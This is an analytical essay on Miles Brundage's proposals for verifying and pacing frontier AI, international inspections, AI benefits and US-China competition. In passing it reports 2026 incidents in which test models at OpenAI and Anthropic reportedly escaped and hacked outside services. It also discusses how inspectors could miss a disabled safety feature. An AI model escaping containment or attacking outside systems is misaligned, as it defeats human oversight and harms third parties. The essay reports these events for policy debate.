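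Such an agency would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for neutrality. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material because the most advanced chips depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and one equipment maker, ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. Inspectors could audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power against minimum safety and security standards. Each developer would then know that the others were at least meeting those standards, which would give them all some room to slow down without a merger.

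Brundage learned from the case of Iran that inspections have limits. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there, but they did not prevent a war. Even after inspectors establish the facts, governments still have to decide what to do about a country that breaks the rules or finds a gap in them.

Some facts are also much harder to establish than others. Inspectors can detect large-scale uranium enrichment more easily than a decision to build a bomb, which Brundage calls a "last mile problem". He expects a similar problem in AI. Tracking the ten largest data centers may be feasible, but it would be much harder to track the top thousand, or to discover that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research.

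An agreement to slow down also depends on having time to respond to violations. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to give other countries that time by keeping Iran about a year away from a weapon. Nobody yet knows the equivalent "breakout time" in AI, but Brundage thinks it might be months, or conceivably hours or even seconds for some specific changes. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could eventually help human inspectors keep up. Until they can, an agreement would be safer if it limited things that change slowly and visibly, such as the number of chips a company uses for AI research.

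In the CERN post, Brundage mentioned that he might start an organization to work on related problems, including how skeptical outsiders could verify that an AI system is safe without weakening its security. He later founded AVERI. According to the summary on his Substack, in May 2025 he called for paying more attention to companies' overall safety and security practices and focusing less exclusively on individual systems. This change is sensible for anyone trying to enforce a slowdown, because a test of a finished model can't show whether the company is secretly training a stronger one.

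Outside scrutiny of this kind is now part of the 2026 debate. Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and to require every frontier company to host independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. A legal requirement would still be important because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they examine, as OpenAI did after the July break-in.

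### The 2026 debate on pacing

In August 2026, after test models at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly escaped and hacked outside services, Brundage published *I worked at OpenAI. Here's how tech companies can prepare for a slowdown* in the Guardian. According to AInauten's summary, he argues that a company can prioritize safety and longer cycles without automatically losing the race, and he sketches how companies could prepare for a slower phase. In 2024 he had looked to a large joint lead to provide room to slow down. The Guardian argument implies that individual companies already have some room, and that they may be cutting corners partly because they underestimate it. OpenAI's short delays in 2026 are consistent with this, but they are little evidence of whether a company could wait a year without losing the race.

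The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* are less optimistic about what a company can do alone. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they propose an international effort on tools for pacing. This is close to Brundage's 2024 diagnosis, without the merger. Their statement now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

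Amodei has since committed Anthropic to a 14-day version of the waiting period. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, contrasts this with a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published the same day, for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Brundage's condition differs from both because he would let AI go far beyond human intelligence, at whatever speed the agreed risk tolerance allows.

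Not everyone accepts that the recent incidents call for a slowdown. MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026) points out that executives who were rivals a few months earlier have united behind Amodei, and suggests that they may be trying to limit the damage to their own companies. It attributes the hacks to badly trained models rather than excessively clever ones, which would make better training the obvious remedy. But there is still a case for slowing down, since better training may take time and a badly trained model does more harm when it is good at hacking. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, and Brundage left OpenAI partly because he expected people to distrust warnings from inside the industry.

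The AI Futures Project thinks these proposals don't go far enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under Plan A, the group's preferred agreement, each country would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the others were doing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the group's estimate that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. If so, Brundage's thousand smaller sites would be less worrying, but inspectors could still miss a disabled safety feature inside a declared data center. The group gives Plan A, or something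 like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance.

Lifland and Brundage also differ over what should trigger a slowdown. Brundage would have the project slow down if it could not meet its risk tolerance, which works only if someone estimates the risk correctly. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments, and he prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. If he is right, a project could underestimate the danger, conclude that it had met Brundage's condition, and continue without slowing down.

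## What Brundage wants to speed up, and why Brundage opposes a race

Brundage wants useful AI to reach more people sooner. He opposes a race between companies or countries to the next level of capability. People call both acceleration, and the two are easy to confuse because the same companies do both with the same chips and money.

### Work and early retirement

When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that AI's upsides could become dramatically bigger. The largest he describes is an end to the obligation to work for a living, which he thinks humanity should eventually achieve and calls one of the strongest arguments for building AI. He thinks AI could bring early retirement within years. That would take economic growth far above normal, though he gives no figure. An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing 20 percent a year doubles in less than four.

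In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He adds that customers may still want a human for some of this work, mainly because they value human involvement itself. In *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, from February 2025, he is quite confident that AI will eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years, and he worries especially about call center workers in developing countries.

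People could therefore lose their wages well before anyone pays them to retire. A rich country might tax its AI companies to support its citizens, but a country whose call centers close may have no AI companies to tax. Brundage's CERN for AI would share its results with the whole world, on the grounds that everyone bears the risk, but it would do so only as its last step.

He also isn't sure that a life without work would be a good one. He mentions *WALL-E*, a film in which machines look after idle, passive humans, and asks how people could get more control over their time without ending up like that.

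### Why useful AI spreads slowly

Some of AI's benefits arrive without help from governments, but Brundage doesn't think enough do. He blames limited resources and poor public understanding of AI. In his view, AI companies have explained their products badly, so people rely on AI where it fails and neglect it where it would help. Even very educated users regularly believe its invented answers. Wider use of AI is therefore only part of what he wants.

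For a short time, OpenAI's best paid model, GPT-4o, was also available for free. Money matters more now because newer models can reason for longer before they answer, and companies charge for the extra reasoning. Brundage fears "a world of cognitive haves and have-nots".

He finds the "AI for good" movement, which applies AI to social problems, well-intentioned but inefficient. Charities and governments have too few technical experts, and nobody has worked out which problems markets will solve unaided. Companies will build coding assistants because programmers pay for them, but a tool for diagnosing a disease that mostly affects poor people may need a subsidy. Someone then has to decide whether to build a specialized tool or wait for general models to get good enough.

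People would not learn to use AI well just because models became more capable, but the research behind those models can make AI cheaper. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost about a tenth as much to use. A slowdown that also held back efficiency research would keep useful AI expensive for longer, though one that limited only the most capable models might not.

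### Benefits that reduce risk

Brundage argues that even someone who cares almost exclusively about AI's risks should take its benefits seriously. Beneficial uses may persuade rivals that they share interests, which would make them less likely to cut corners. Beneficial uses may also make society more resilient to AI that is more powerful or more widely abused.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that the US government fix security holes in open-source software on a large scale. Because people all over the world use that software, the repairs would show that American AI can benefit other countries and would make those countries' computers harder to attack.

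The argument from resilience is the more convincing of the two, because a repaired program is harder to break into regardless of what Beijing thinks of the people who repaired it. The argument from shared interests is weaker because economic benefits are also a source of power. In a January 2025 interview, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Schneider (2025) observed that differences in growth rates did much to decide the Cold War. Brundage agreed that the United States gains both economically and militarily from having the stronger AI sector. His chapter lists a massive gap in growth rates as a possible trigger of a preemptive war. If he is right about that, AI's benefits will ease a rivalry only when both sides get a good share of them.

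### The cost of delay

A slowdown delays any benefits of stronger AI. If stronger AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, 100,000 more people would die for each year the treatment is delayed. Brundage doesn't estimate how much harm the delay would cause.

Spreading the benefits faster could make up for some of the delay. Suppose researchers are three years from discovering a treatment, which then takes six years to reach most patients. A one-year slowdown in AI would push the discovery back to year four. Most patients would still have the treatment by year nine if it spread in five years instead of six, although the earliest patients would get it a year later. A slowdown need not delay work that existing AI can do, and Brundage would move staff and chips to such uses during one.

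Delay would also help call center workers, who would keep their wages for longer, and governments, which would have more time to prepare for the job losses. The effects of a slowdown depend on the rate it is compared with. Dean Ball, who signed the 2026 statement on pacing and whom Mowshowitz quotes, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that is still much faster than today's. Patients would then get new treatments later than they would without a slowdown, but sooner than at today's rate.

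Selling more AI can also pay for faster progress at the frontier, a difficulty that Brundage's 2024 case for beneficial uses doesn't address. Amodei writes that companies devote all their savings from greater efficiency to training smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". Extra revenue loosens that limit. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company in that position would probably spend much of what it earned from hospitals on its next model. In the short run, chips that serve hospitals can't also train models, but over several years the revenue buys more chips. Public money for narrow medical tools would speed up the frontier less than sales of ever more capable general models.

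### Why no country gets a monopoly

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed many Americans by releasing R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, published that February, Brundage argued that R1 was only the latest sign that superhuman AI will be easier and cheaper to build than most people think. Developers need millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing power and data, and dozens to hundreds of very talented people. While he was at OpenAI, other companies matched each of its advances within a few years, and typically within months. They usually spent much less because they could build on published research.

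China has the skill to build advanced AI, and Brundage expected it to get more chips, with a growing share made domestically. He concluded that the United States might stay ahead but could not keep superhuman AI to itself. He compared R1 to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite, which showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit with a serious effort, not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall.

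That April, he and Werner wrote that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones some months later, and that this gap had shrunk. They thought export controls had slowed China but would only delay it from eventually catching up.

### Amodei's case for a lead

A few days before Brundage's post, Amodei argued for keeping China behind in AI. He wrote that if China could get millions of chips, it and the United States would probably both have AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and China might then take a commanding lead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If export controls kept the chips from China, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He said the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian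 countries, and that everyone should still get AI's benefits in science and medicine.

Brundage and Werner argue, against Amodei, that such a monopoly is contrary to the nature of the technology. One of their reasons is that ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance. But this doesn't show that a rival will catch up. In an example Amodei gives, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. On those figures, a country that always spends ten times as much as its rival stays 20 percentage points ahead.

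The rival does, however, reach each level eventually. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold each year. A country with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's present level in

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 20 months, by which time the leader would have moved on. So Brundage can be right that China will get very capable AI, and Amodei can be right that the United States could stay ahead. They disagree about what the lead is worth.

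Brundage concedes that the United States might build dramatically better models if AI takes over AI research, but he argues that even second place would give China very powerful military and economic capabilities. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume, gives a stronger reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, that country could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's territory instead.

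Brundage and Amodei agree about export controls. Brundage told Schneider that the United States has several reasons to slow down Chinese AI, and that the controls work, though imperfectly. He would prefer more targeted controls, possibly with trackers on chips, that let China use AI for civilian purposes. Withholding chips makes it harder to reassure Beijing, which he also wants to do. It may also weaken one restraint on war, because China has less to lose from a conflict that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their best chips.

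### How a race could lead to war

Brundage thinks a race is dangerous even for the country that is winning. In his 2024 post, he warned that treating AI as a zero-sum contest between democracies and autocracies raises the risk of corner-cutting and of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He and Werner later wrote that if the United States used AI mainly to seek military supremacy or stir up dissent in China, the Chinese Communist Party might conclude that American AI threatened its rule. It could respond by invading Taiwan sooner, attacking other weak points in the chip supply, merging China's AI companies into one national champion, or building an enormous data center faster than the United States could. As of April 2025, they did not think the Party saw AI this way yet, which is why they wanted to act soon.

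Brundage's chapter adds two more routes to war. One country might strike first because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Or automated military systems might react to each other so quickly that serious fighting starts before anyone can stop it, much as trading programs helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop hotlines and theories of deterrence, but Brundage thinks AI could change the military balance within weeks or months.

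He also gives evidence that competition already weakens safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. By 2025, outside testers typically got days or weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of this change. But companies also kept releasing models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found, which better procedures should have prevented.

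Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, argues in the same volume that moving faster could be safer. She thinks wars start when countries misjudge each other, so the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Getting through it quickly, and openly enough for rivals to follow each other's progress, would reduce the uncertainty. AGI could then help leaders foresee how other countries would react to their decisions.

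Her argument depends on how long that period is. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and cutting 20 years of uncertainty to ten could make a large difference. Brundage's forecast left only about two years, so going faster would remove little uncertainty and leave less time to set up hotlines. Kreps's argument also requires rivals to reveal their progress, but a race gives them reasons to hide it. A slowdown with inspections would make their progress visible without speeding it up.

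### Competing without racing

Brundage and Werner propose competing with China while cooperating on dangers to both countries, such as engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control. They want the two governments to find ways to check each other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. In 2026 the think tank IFP similarly recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

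Brundage would back such rules with force if necessary. His chapter proposes common safety standards, audits, and penalties that escalate from lost chip access to tariffs and embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He argues that such action would differ from the preemptive war he fears because it would punish a country for violating a well-defined standard, though a country that had never accepted the standard might not see the difference.

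### Slowing something that spreads

If AI is too cheap and easy to copy for anyone to monopolize, it is also hard to slow down. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, Brundage points out that the announcement of o1 immediately set off research projects in many countries, even though OpenAI revealed very little about how it worked. His argument against racing therefore also counts against any slowdown that only one country adopts.

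The problem is less severe where followers depend on learning from the leader, because they slow down when the leader does. Brundage also notes that hardware spreads more slowly than ideas, so someone who stole a model would still need large data centers to run it at scale. A limit on chips should therefore hold better than a limit on research.

It would still weaken with time. At Amodei's fourfold rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,000 in two years, making it much easier for inspectors to miss. Brundage wants society to prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread in any case, because the safeguards of a few leading companies will not protect people from everyone else's AI. In the Schneider interview, he named some missing defenses, including better preparation for pandemics and digital identity systems that AI can't fool.
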